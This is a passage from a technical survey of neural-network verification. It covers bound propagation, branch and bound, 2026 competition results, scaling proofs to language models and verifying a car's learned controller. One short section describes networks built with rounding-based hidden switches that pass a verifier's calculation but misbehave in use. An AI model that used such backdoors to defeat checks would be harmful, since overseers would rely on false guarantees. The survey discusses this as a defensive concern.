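Intervals do worse on the two-unit network. As x goes from −1 to 1, the first unit ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.5, so the computed upper limit for g is 1 − 0 = 1. But g could reach 1 only if x were 1 in the first unit and at most 0.5 in the second. As in the earlier calculation with x₁ and x₂, the intervals don't record that the terms share an input. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that this loss of information compounds from layer to layer, so the limits can widen exponentially as a network gets deeper.

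CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose a unit's input z can lie anywhere from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. Then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin.

For an upper limit on g, we need the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second, because g subtracts the second unit. The first unit's input runs from −1 to 1, so its upper line is (x + 1)/2. Therefore

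g(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5).

With α = 0, the right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1, no better than the interval. With α = 1 it is largest at x = −1 and equals 1.5, which is worse. But with α = 0.5 the terms in x cancel, and the limit is 0.75 for every x.

The original CROWN picks each slope by a fixed rule. The usual rule would choose α = 0 here, because more of the second unit's input range lies below zero than above. α-CROWN instead improves the slopes with gradient descent, the technique people use to train networks. It may not find the best slopes in a large network, but every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so the result is sound whenever the program stops.

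In a network with many layers, CROWN works back from the output. It replaces each unit with one of the two lines, chosen by the sign of the unit's current coefficient, until only the network's inputs remain. The lines depend on each unit's l and u, which the program has to compute first. LeCates and Wu's tool begins with intervals, which are enough for the stable units, and then runs CROWN again to narrow the range of each unit that might be on or off. Narrower ranges bring the two lines closer together and sometimes show that a unit is stable.

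### Splitting into cases

Even the best slope gives an upper bound of 0.75 on g for the two-unit network, which is too high to prove that g never exceeds 0.6. The remaining error comes from the first unit, where the upper line is far above the ReLU near x = 0. Branch and bound removes this error by splitting there.

If x is at most 0, both units are off and g is zero. If x is at least 0, the first unit simply returns x, so

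g(x) ≤ x − α(x − 0.5).

The best slope is now α = 1, which gives a limit of 0.5 for every x. The limits in both cases are below 0.6, so the property holds. The split also changed the best slope for the second unit, which is why verifiers optimise the slopes again in each case. With intervals alone, the limit for x from 0 to 1 would still be 1. A verifier that used only intervals and kept halving the range would need ten pieces to prove the same property.

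In this example, splitting on the first unit is the same as splitting the range of x. For a unit deep inside a network, the condition "this unit is on" describes a complicated region of inputs, and a plain bound computation would ignore it. β-CROWN uses the condition by adding a multiple of it to the bound. Suppose the upper bound is 1 − 2x for x from −1 to 1, and the case being checked requires x to be at least 0. Ignoring the requirement gives a limit of 3. Since 2x is never negative in this case, adding it keeps the bound valid and lowers the limit to 1. The multiplier, here 2, is the β in the method's name, and the program optimises it together with the slopes. Earlier methods solved a separate linear program for each case, while β-CROWN can process thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

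A verifier can also split the input ranges. This works well for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. Halving the ranges one at a time would achieve little for an image with 3,072 colour values, so for images verifiers mostly split on units. Splitting on a well-chosen unit can settle many others. Some tools save further work by recording combinations already shown to be impossible. NeuralSAT, for example, borrows this idea from 3-SAT solvers.

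Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, at least with exact arithmetic, because once every unit is fixed, a case contains only linear formulas, which the program can solve exactly. In principle the program could have to check all 2³⁰⁰ combinations for an ACAS Xu network, but the limits usually settle a case after only a few units are fixed.

### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues report how thirteen verifiers performed in VNN-COMP 2026. The main track had 3,373 questions in 24 benchmarks, and each question had a time limit. The tools ran on rented machines of equal cost. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others received a proportion of that, so a benchmark with 12 questions counted as much as one with 1,080.

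α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above, won again, as it has every year since 2021. It scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points and settled 94% of the questions (3,164), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A tool called vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and settled 92%. PyRAT came third and settled 79%.

These results on individual benchmarks vary much more:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled by vibecheck |
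|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% | 79% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% | 89% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 88.9% |

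Parameter count alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The largest network, the image classifier VGG16, was easier to verify than transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The VGG16 questions range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole picture slightly. If only a few pixels change, most units stay on or stay off, and the verifier can treat those units exactly, no matter how many there are. α,β-CROWN took less than half a minute on each of fifteen VGG16 questions and about 18 minutes on each of the other three. Transformers contain operations that are harder to approximate with straight lines than ReLU is, and in the transformer questions all 3,072 input numbers may change.

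The overall figure of 94% also depends on which questions people chose. Nearly a third of them concern the tiny sentence classifiers. These networks receive lists of 30 numbers derived from the output of a much larger language model, which nobody verified. Without these questions, the winner's share falls to 91%. But the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet questions leave out pictures that basic CROWN could verify, so they are harder than a random sample. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, and all teams could tune their tools to the benchmarks. An engineer with a new network should expect a lower success rate, or at least expect to have to adjust the tool's settings.

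SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, gives an indication of how much branching (splitting a problem into cases) contributes, because it never branches. It looks for a counterexample by following the gradient, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. The organisers credited it with 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, but 27% as many proofs. The comparison is inexact because SuperSimple settled nothing on eight benchmarks, possibly for lack of features unrelated to branching. Even so, it seems that simple methods can find most of the violations that entrants find, but that most proofs need more elaborate methods.

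Two benchmarks are particularly relevant to our car. The first, described earlier, checks distance estimates on generated pictures of a vehicle. α,β-CROWN proved that the estimate stays within its permitted range for 8 of the 21 questions, found a counterexample for 12, and left one open. This is impressive for networks with up to 68 million parameters, but it was possible because only five numbers vary. The second is a new benchmark on adaptive cruise control, the task of our car's controller. It was part of the smaller extended track, and α,β-CROWN settled all 50 questions, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Many of the properties people would like to prove are false, and it is useful to learn this before anyone drives the car.

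Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. The tool combines known methods with a branch-and-bound solver that its makers describe as "maybe new". Bak has long experience in the field, helps organise the competition and proposed three of the benchmarks, so the result doesn't show what a beginner could do with an AI model. Still, vibecheck came close to a verifier that a large team developed over many years, and the organisers found no incorrect result from it in the main track.

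### Training networks that are easier to verify

If a network is hard to verify, one option is to train another that is both robust and easy to prove robust. Certified training does this by computing interval limits on the network's outputs during training and penalising the network when those limits allow a wrong answer. Using this penalty alone tends to constrain the network too much, so newer methods combine it with a penalty based on the worst altered image that an attack can find.

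Ladner and colleagues report standard and certified accuracy for six image classifiers trained in this way. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved, within 1,000 seconds, that no permitted change alters the answer.

| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
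|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes. A change of 2/255 means that each colour value may move by up to 0.8% of its full range. Conventionally trained networks reach about 95% accuracy on these photographs, although they usually have more complex designs. Requiring robustness to changes of 8/255 (3.1%) instead of 2/255 lowers standard accuracy by another 26 percentage points.

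Certified training would be a poor choice for our car's camera. Its estimates would be less accurate, so the car would need a larger gap, and there would still be no proof that covers fog. Certified training makes more sense where someone might tamper slightly with the pictures, or for networks with a few physical inputs.

The unresolved cases also make it hard to compare networks. With changes of 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one. But if all its unresolved pictures were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, while the normal network could reach at most 72.6%. So the wide network may be more robust. Its 1,433 unresolved questions took almost 17 days of computing, and nobody knows how much longer they would need.

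### How a verifier can be wrong

A false proof is hard to notice, whether it comes from a bug or from an unsound method. If one tool claims a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the organisers of VNN-COMP accept the claim. In 2026 they credited SobolBox with 204 proofs, although it only samples inputs and had not proved any of the properties. Most of these properties are probably true, since other tools proved many of them.

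ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, typically in about a second each, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark leaves out nearly all the questions for which an attack could find a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would also have received full marks. ACT may have a much better method for transformers, or it may be unsound on them. Caution is warranted because the organisers marked ten of its answers to other benchmarks as incorrect.

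Researchers have built several tests to catch false proofs, including SoundnessBench, the set of problems with planted counterexamples mentioned earlier. On its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN received credit for 14 proofs and 45 counterexamples, and had one answer marked incorrect. CORA, a verifier from Munich, also proved 14 properties and made no false claims, but it found none of the counterexamples. NeuralSAT had eight answers marked incorrect.

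Another benchmark uses the translation from 3-SAT to turn 100 logical problems with known answers into networks, so the right verdicts are known too. Four tools got all 100 right. SuperSimple had 14 answers marked as incorrect, though it builds on the same library of bounds as the winner. A third kind of test, which ACT includes, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every intermediate value lies within the limits the verifier computed. A value outside those limits reveals a bug even if the final answer is right.

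A verifier that ignores rounding can be wrong about the network that runs, even if the verifier has no bugs, as the SoftSign example showed. Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of the steps. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Someone could build a network that uses such a sum as a hidden switch, so that it behaves well in the verifier's calculation and badly in use.

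Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who built such backdoors and others who searched ordinary verified networks for inputs where rounding invalidates the proof. They also explain that the exact calculation is difficult to verify because the usual file format for networks does not fix the order of operations, and software may choose a different algorithm for the same layer depending on the machine and the workload.

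The verifier's calculations also involve rounding. LeCates and Wu acknowledge that their tool, like other leading ones, computes its limits in floating-point arithmetic, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding error. A program can avoid this problem by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. PyRAT's developers say it is sound despite rounding on ordinary processors, but they do not extend the claim to graphics processors, which PyRAT needs for large networks.

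How much rounding errors matter depends on the margin and on who made the network. In the two-unit example, the proof gives a limit of 0.5 where 0.6 would be enough, and rounding errors of less than a millionth cannot close that gap. Engineers can ask for a similar margin when a network comes from an honest source. If the source is untrusted, a margin calculated over the real numbers offers little protection, because the source may have designed the network to magnify rounding errors.

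Rounding also complicates checking counterexamples. In earlier competitions, an input could lie slightly outside the permitted set and still count as a counterexample. One tool could therefore correctly prove a property for the permitted set while another produced an accepted counterexample just outside it. Since 2026, the input has had to meet its limits exactly. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not use the result against a tool that claims a proof.

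A better solution is for the verifier to output a proof that a simpler program can check. For the two-unit network, the proof would consist of the split at x = 0 and the slope used in each case, and checking it would take a few lines of arithmetic. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can already produce proofs for several types of network. A separate checker for these proofs uses exact arithmetic, which avoids rounding but makes it slower. The organisers of VNN-COMP hope eventually to require such proofs from every entrant, which would stop lucky guesses and unsound methods from earning points for a proof.

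## Extending network verification to larger models

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition, VGG16, has 138 million parameters. Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, has about 500 times as many. Verifying a model of that size presents four obstacles: the verifier runs out of memory, its bounds become too loose to prove anything, there are too many possible inputs, and nobody has a precise statement of what to prove. Better hardware helps mainly with the memory problem.

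### Memory

Bound propagation needs memory for the network's weights and for the coefficients that CROWN computes as it works backward from the output. Standard tools keep both on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units, whose weights alone take about 4 gigabytes. In June 2026 they adapted two methods that developers already use to train large models.

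Tensor parallelism splits every matrix, and the arithmetic done with it, between processors. With two processors, peak memory on each fell from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. Splitting can also loosen the bounds. CROWN needs the range of each ReLU's input, and computing it precisely would force the processors to exchange data at every step, so the program uses intervals inside the split layers instead. This made no difference with one pair of split layers, but the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 with two pairs and by up to 792 with three. They were still sound, but bounds that are off by hundreds are useless for comparing the scores of two classes.

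Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the storage. Each processor holds half of every weight matrix. The processors assemble the full matrix just before they need it and delete the copy afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single processor. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

Neither method helps much once branch and bound starts, because α-CROWN then stores a separate slope for each unit in each case it is working on. For a small digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes, and splitting the weights raised peak memory slightly, from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the slopes should be split next. They tested with only two processors, so it is unclear how far either method scales. A cruder way to save memory is to process fewer cases at a time,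 at the expense of speed. In their measurements, processing 512 cases at a time instead of 4,096 cut the peak to 212 megabytes, but the program got through only an eighth as many cases in ten rounds.

### Why attention is hard to bound

Language models and many image models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. An attention layer receives a list of vectors, one for each word or image patch, and computes a query, a key and a value from each. Multiplying one vector's query by another's key gives a score. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which produces positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values.

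The first difficulty is that attention multiplies two quantities that both change with the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, the graph of xy is saddle-shaped, so no plane follows it closely. For example, 1 + x − y and 1 − x + y are both upper bounds on xy in this range. At x = 1 and y = −1, where xy is −1, the first gives 3 and the second gives −1. At x = −1 and y = 1, these two values are swapped.

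An earlier verifier always used the same one of the two planes. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) instead search for the best mixture of the two, much as α-CROWN searches for slopes. They tested ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative, including transformers with up to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. For each review, they measured how far one word's vector could move while the classification provably stayed the same. With one layer, the new method did little better than the earlier one. With six layers, the proved distance was up to 3.6 times as large, and for TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times, presumably because the earlier verifier's errors have more chances to grow in a deeper network.

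Softmax also makes the verifier's bounds looser. Suppose our car's perception network has an attention layer that averages distance hints of 10, 20 and 30 metres from three parts of the picture, with every score between 0 and 1. Each weight then lies between 0.155 and 0.576. A verifier that multiplies every hint by its largest possible weight gets an upper limit of 34.6 metres, although no average of these hints can exceed 30. If it also uses the fact that the weights add up to 1, the limit drops to 24.2. The true maximum is 23.6 metres, which occurs when the 30-metre hint has the highest possible score and the other two have the lowest.

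Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that the maximum is always reached by giving values above some cutoff their highest score and the rest their lowest, so a program only has to try each cutoff. They also prove that the ranges of the scores alone cannot give a tighter bound, so further progress has to come from tracking how the scores depend on one another and on the values. Their experiments used attention models for small images such as handwritten digits.

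In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) track some of these dependencies and verify properties of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. One property is that an attention head, one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel, gives the same word the largest weight under every small change to the word vectors. In the first layer of the 124-million-parameter version, they certified this property in 70.2% of cases. Attacks failed to break it in 72.7% of cases, so at most another 2.5 percentage points could have been certified.

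Zhang and colleagues' results for deeper layers are not strict proofs. The method replaces the preceding layers with a linear formula, estimates the formula's error at a sample of points, and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. The error between the sampled points could be larger than the estimate. Using this method, they report a rate of 41.1% for the second layer of a 355-million-parameter GPT-2, at about 45 minutes per sample. For the smaller GPT-2 as a whole, they report that the predicted next word stays the same in 20 of 50 cases. In one of their tests, on the last layer of a tiny four-layer transformer, the method certified 34 of 40 cases, while the attack broke eight of the same 40. If those figures are right, the attack broke at least two of the certified cases, so those certificates were false. A rigorous limit on the error exists, but on that network it was at least 75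 times the estimate.

### What counts as a set of prompts

A slightly changed picture is still a picture, so "all pictures within 1%" is a meaningful set. Text doesn't work this way, because no word lies 1% of the way from "brake" to "accelerate". Verifiers usually vary the word vectors instead of the words. But by Zhang and colleagues' own calibration, their typical changes cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the region around a sentence contains no other sentence. A proof about that region shows that the computation is stable, but it covers only one text that a user could type.

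Researchers can choose a set with more real text in several ways. The simplest is to list synonyms for each word. Ten words with five options each give 9.8 million sentences. Zhang and colleagues also try a region that encloses five paraphrases of a sentence, which necessarily includes all the meaningless mixtures between them. The most ambitious set is every prompt up to some length. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words), so there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

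Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (October 2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only run the model might have to try every possible text. They propose replacing the model with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. The automaton has a finite number of states and reads one token at a time. Each move between states carries a number. Multiplying the numbers along each path that reads a text, then adding the results for all such paths, gives the text's weight. If these weights match the language model's probabilities, standard algorithms can combine the automaton with a rule about forbidden phrases and calculate how likely the model is to break the rule.

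To build the automaton, Agarwal and colleagues first rewrite attention as a set of running totals that a program updates token by token. They then fill in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output for that beginning and ending joined together. If every row is a combination of the same r rows, an automaton with r states reproduces the table exactly. Otherwise, the automaton approximates the table.

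The table is too large to fill in practice. With GPT-2's vocabulary, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, it has 6.4 × 10¹⁸ entries, which would take 200 years to fill at a billion a second. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation grows exponentially, and say this kept them from trying the method on real transformers. The construction also covers only one layer, and it doesn't account for the fact that its running totals depend on the last token. A program that reads from left to right has not yet reached that token, so it would need separate totals for every token that might come last. The proposal usefully links two theories, but it is still far from a way to verify a language model.

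### What one could prove about a language model

Even if someone solved all these problems and could prove local robustness for any language model, the proof would be little help in judging whether the model is harmful. A model that explains how to make a poison in response to a request and every slight variation of it is locally robust. A model that robustly refuses one request may still comply when the user words it quite differently, because the new wording lies far outside the region the proof covers.

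Some other properties are precise but no closer to safety. *Sable* (2026) concerns cryptographic proofs that an answer came from a particular set of weights. Earlier systems produced such proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes per answer. These proofs would expose a company that secretly served a cheaper model, but they don't show whether an answer is harmful. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model writes the weights of a small network from a specification, and a certificate identifies the inputs on which the network is exact. According to the paper's impact statement, a wrong specification, such as an outdated tax schedule, is "certified just as readily".

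One can prove something about harm by letting a program decide which replies are acceptable. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for one prompt at a time. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so its replies form a tree. The verifier repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished reply and uses the program to check each finished one. If the replies that pass have a total probability of 70%, those that fail have 12%, and those still unfinished have 18%, then the probability of an acceptable reply is between 70% and 88%, because the unfinished replies could all fail or all pass. These limits are valid whenever the search stops.

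Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B. One task was to complete C or C++ code without introducing a known kind of security flaw, after instructions meant to provoke one. A prompt counted as safe if the model's probability of giving an acceptable reply was at least 90%. For Llama, the verifier proved 155 of 300 prompts risky and 25 safe, and could not decide the other 120. It took about two minutes per prompt.

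The method scales to 70 billion parameters because it runs the model normally instead of computing bounds over a set of inputs, which avoids the problem of loose bounds. But the result covers only a single prompt, replies of at most 32 tokens, and what the judging program classifies as harmful. In the test for toxic language, that judge was itself a neural network. The label "safe" also allows one in ten replies to be unacceptable.

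A sample of prompts shows with 95% confidence that at least 46% of the prompts in the distribution behind the coding test are risky for Llama. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also looks for danger, using the model's internal activations to steer the search towards replies that are likely to be harmful. It computes a lower limit on the probability of harm, which can prove that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Danger is generally easier to prove than safety, because a few likely bad replies are enough, while a proof of safety has to cover replies that account for nearly all the probability.

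### Weaker guarantees that scale further

Engineers who can choose a network's design can make the network easy to certify. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents image classifiers whose outputs never move further than their inputs do. Most of the layers only rotate or reflect the data, which preserves distances. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier of this kind gives its answer by the sign of its output. If the output is 0.8, no change to the input smaller than 0.8 can reverse the answer. The certificate needs one ordinary run of the network and no branching.

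Hu and colleagues scaled this design to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network classified 41.0% of the photographs correctly, and for 22.4% it was also provably robust to changes of size 1. Such a change, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each colour value by about 0.26% of its range. Ordinary classifiers get more than 80% right, so this design is much less accurate. Larger versions did better, and in a test with 400 of the classes, quadrupling the width raised the provably robust share from 22.9% to 30.0%. The design leaves out attention because attention has no simple limit of this kind. Agarwal and colleagues argue that imposing one would weaken the sharp selection that makes transformers useful.

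Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each, and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer occurs with probability p, which is above one half. Then no change to the input smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the majority answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, this distance is 1.16. But a program can only estimate p from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, not to the original network. If our car used 1,000 noisy copies of each picture, it would have to run its perception network 10,000 times a second, and the noise would make its answers less accurate.

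Conformal prediction gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a worst-case one. Suppose engineers take 999 pictures with known gaps, sort the perception network's errors by size, and find that the 990th smallest is 1.8 metres. If the next picture comes from the same conditions, the estimate will be within 1.8 metres of the true gap with probability at least 99%, whatever the network's size or design. But the 99% is again an average, so the network may fail more often in fog, and at ten pictures a second it allows about one failure every ten seconds. To guarantee a failure rate of at most one in a million, the engineers would need at least 999,999 pictures.

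The last approach tries to use an understanding of how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studies small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, running the network on all 16.8 million lists would prove its exact accuracy, but each number added to the list multiplies the work by 64. If researchers know that the network gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it, a program can check these two steps separately with far fewer calculations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method of turning an explanation into a program that computes a worst-case lower limit on accuracy. A more faithful explanation gives a higher limit and a shorter proof.

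Every explanation leaves out small errors, and a proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the same direction. Ten errors of 0.1 could total 1, though independent errors would typically total about 0.3. "Compact Proofs" identifies this accumulation as a key obstacle and suggests reasoning about typical errors instead, which would no longer give a proof. Its experiments used attention-only transformers with a single layer.

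Zhang and colleagues also computed certificates for two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 that earlier researchers had identified as detectors of repeated words. They proved that one head kept its focus on the same word under very small changes in all 60 test sentences, but could prove this for the other head in only one. The failed proofs don't show that the second head is unstable, but its label has much weaker support.

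### The largest models so far

| Guarantee | Largest model | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the probability of an unacceptable reply (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | All other prompts, and longer replies |
| The answer came from given weights (earlier systems that *Sable* describes) | 13 billion | Whether the answer is safe |
| Robustness of a specially designed image classifier (Hu and colleagues) | 2 billion | Ordinary designs, and visible changes such as fog |
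| Verdicts on the robustness of an ordinary image classifier (2026 competition) | VGG16, 138 million | Many of the changes affect only a few pixels |
| Stable attention in a language model's first layer (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-2, 124 million | The other eleven layers, and any other text |
| Same verdict on a review after a small change to one word's vector (Liu and colleagues) | Transformers with up to six layers | Changes to several words |
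| Lower limit on accuracy from an explanation (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*) | One attention layer | Every other kind of layer |

The guarantees at the top of the table extend to large models because each covers only one prompt or one answer. None of the results proves that a large language model behaves acceptably on a varied set of prompts. For the strongest commercial models, only the developers could attempt even the first kind of guarantee, because it requires the model's full next-token probabilities.

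### Hatfield-Dodds's case against verifying AI

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a program-testing library with about a million users. In his 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but thinks many papers over-claim. He first argues that verifying a model's weights is intractable, because even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. He adds that a proof that treats the model's rounded numbers as real numbers would be irrelevant.

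Two years later, the table lists proofs about models of that size, but they mostly avoid his objection. One requires a specially designed model, and the others cover only a single run or prompt. His objection still holds for an ordinary language model and a varied set of prompts. He overstates the problem of rounding, though, because a wide enough margin can absorb rounding errors in a network from an honest source.

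Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that proving something about the surrounding system, or checking an agent's actions as it takes them, removes the need to verify the weights. Hatfield-Dodds's second argument is that this only moves the problem into the world model. He gives the example of a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for people, and he thinks such proofs would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. This objection is strong where the science is missing, but weak for our car's brakes.

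His third argument is about AI that writes verified software. He broadly supports the idea but denies that it can replace work on the safety of general AI, because ordinary software won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. A tool that only gives advice is not a stable alternative either, because someone can turn it into an agent with a simple loop that asks for the best next action, carries out the answer, and repeats.

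In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) is more hopeful about software. He proposes using neural networks to write verified programs instead of deploying the networks directly, and conjectures that people can extract a larger share of a network's knowledge as the network becomes more intelligent. If he is right, fewer tasks would require an unverified network. Recognising pedestrians is a hard case for this conjecture, because nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like.

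Others reply that attackers with capable AI will search systematically for any remaining flaw, so tests that find most flaws will no longer be enough. That is a good reason to want proofs, particularly for ordinary software, but it doesn't make large networks easier to verify.

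## Verifying a learned controller together with its sensors and surroundings

Our car's controller is tiny compared with a language model, so a network verifier can often check a property of it in seconds. But each check covers a single decision, and a proof about the car has to cover the closed loop, in which every decision affects the next, for the whole trip.

### How errors build up

Suppose both cars travel at about 20 m/s and our car tries to keep a target gap. Let x be the deviation from the target in metres, so that x = −3 means 3 metres too close. To keep the arithmetic short, let each step last one second, and let the ideal correction remove a fifth of the deviation per step. The network only approximates this correction, so

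next x = 0.8x + w,

where w is the error of the correction in metres. Suppose someone has proved that w is never larger than 1 metre in either direction.

A car that starts exactly on target can then be 1 metre off after one step, 1.8 metres after two and 2.44 after three. In the closed loop, the deviation approaches 5 metres but never exceeds it, because at 5 metres the ideal correction removes 1 metre per step, which is the most the error can add. If the correction removed only a twentieth of the deviation per step, the limit would be 20 metres. With no correction, the errors could add up to 60 metres in a minute.

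The deviation can also make the network's errors larger. If the network was trained on trips close to the target gap, its training data included few examples 5 metres away from it, and it may be less accurate there. The proof that w is at most 1 metre therefore has to cover every deviation the car can reach.

### Computing every state the car can reach

The most direct method is to compute the reachable set step by step and check that it contains no unsafe state. A program first bounds the controller's outputs for all states in the current set. It then applies the equations of motion to those states and outputs to get the next set. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 1.8 metres of the target after one step, 2.44 after two and 4.57 after ten.

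For most systems the exact set is too complicated to compute, so the program computes a larger set that contains it. The excess from each step carries over into the next, which can ruin the result even in our example. The correction is −0.2x + w, which lies between −1.2 and 1.2 when x is between −1 and 1. A program that stores only these two ranges, and not how the correction depends on x, adds them and gets ±2.2 metres instead of ±1.8. After ten steps it gets ±32 metres, although the true deviation never exceeds 5.

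Better tools avoid this by storing formulas instead of ranges. A Taylor model, for example, describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval. Programs that enclose the set of possible states in an upright box also lose precision whenever the motion rotates the set, because an upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area. Splitting the starting states into smaller groups helps with both problems but takes longer.

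*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 benchmark systems with neural controllers. ARCH-COMP is a yearly "friendly competition" without a ranking. In one benchmark, which is close to our example, a car at 30 m/s follows another at 32 m/s, with a gap of 79 to 100 metres, and the front car starts to brake at about 2 m/s². The tools have to show that for the next 5 seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds, or 52 metres in total at 30 m/s. All four succeeded, and the slowest took 3.2 seconds. However, the proof ends while the front car is still braking and travelling at about 23 m/s.

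Other benchmarks were harder. The table gives the time each of three tools took to prove the property:

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a braking car, 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Bringing a small drone to a set height, 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | No proof |
| Keeping a double pendulum within limits, 1 s | No proof | 67 s | 14 min |
| Steering a robot past an obstacle, ordinary training | 6.9 min | 2.2 min | No proof |
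| The same, with training for robustness | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Docking a spacecraft within a speed limit, 40 s | No proof | No result | No proof |

The two robot controllers have the same size and task. The second learned from whole sets of states instead of single states, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the first.

Nobody has solved the docking problem. The spacecraft seems to behave well in simulations, but CORA's reachable set grows too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the specification, in which the speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance. JuliaReach can prove the property if the range of starting speeds is halved.

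None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons, and the verification verdicts have hardly changed since 2025. The controllers receive exact measurements of position and speed, so none of the benchmarks includes a camera.

### Where the excess comes from

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends branch and bound to closed loops. Its program, CLIPPER, combines all time steps into one calculation, so it can track how each state depends on earlier ones. It puts linear bounds around both the equations of motion and the network. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the range of a neuron or of a state, including states at intermediate time steps. In tests on two systems, splitting intermediate states as well as starting states made the final sets smaller by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7.

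CLIPPER handled 10 of 12 problems from the ARCH-COMP collection, compared with 8 for CORA, the next best. CLIPPER proved the property in six of the 10 and computed the reachable sets in the other four, where the property is false. The car-following proof took half a second.

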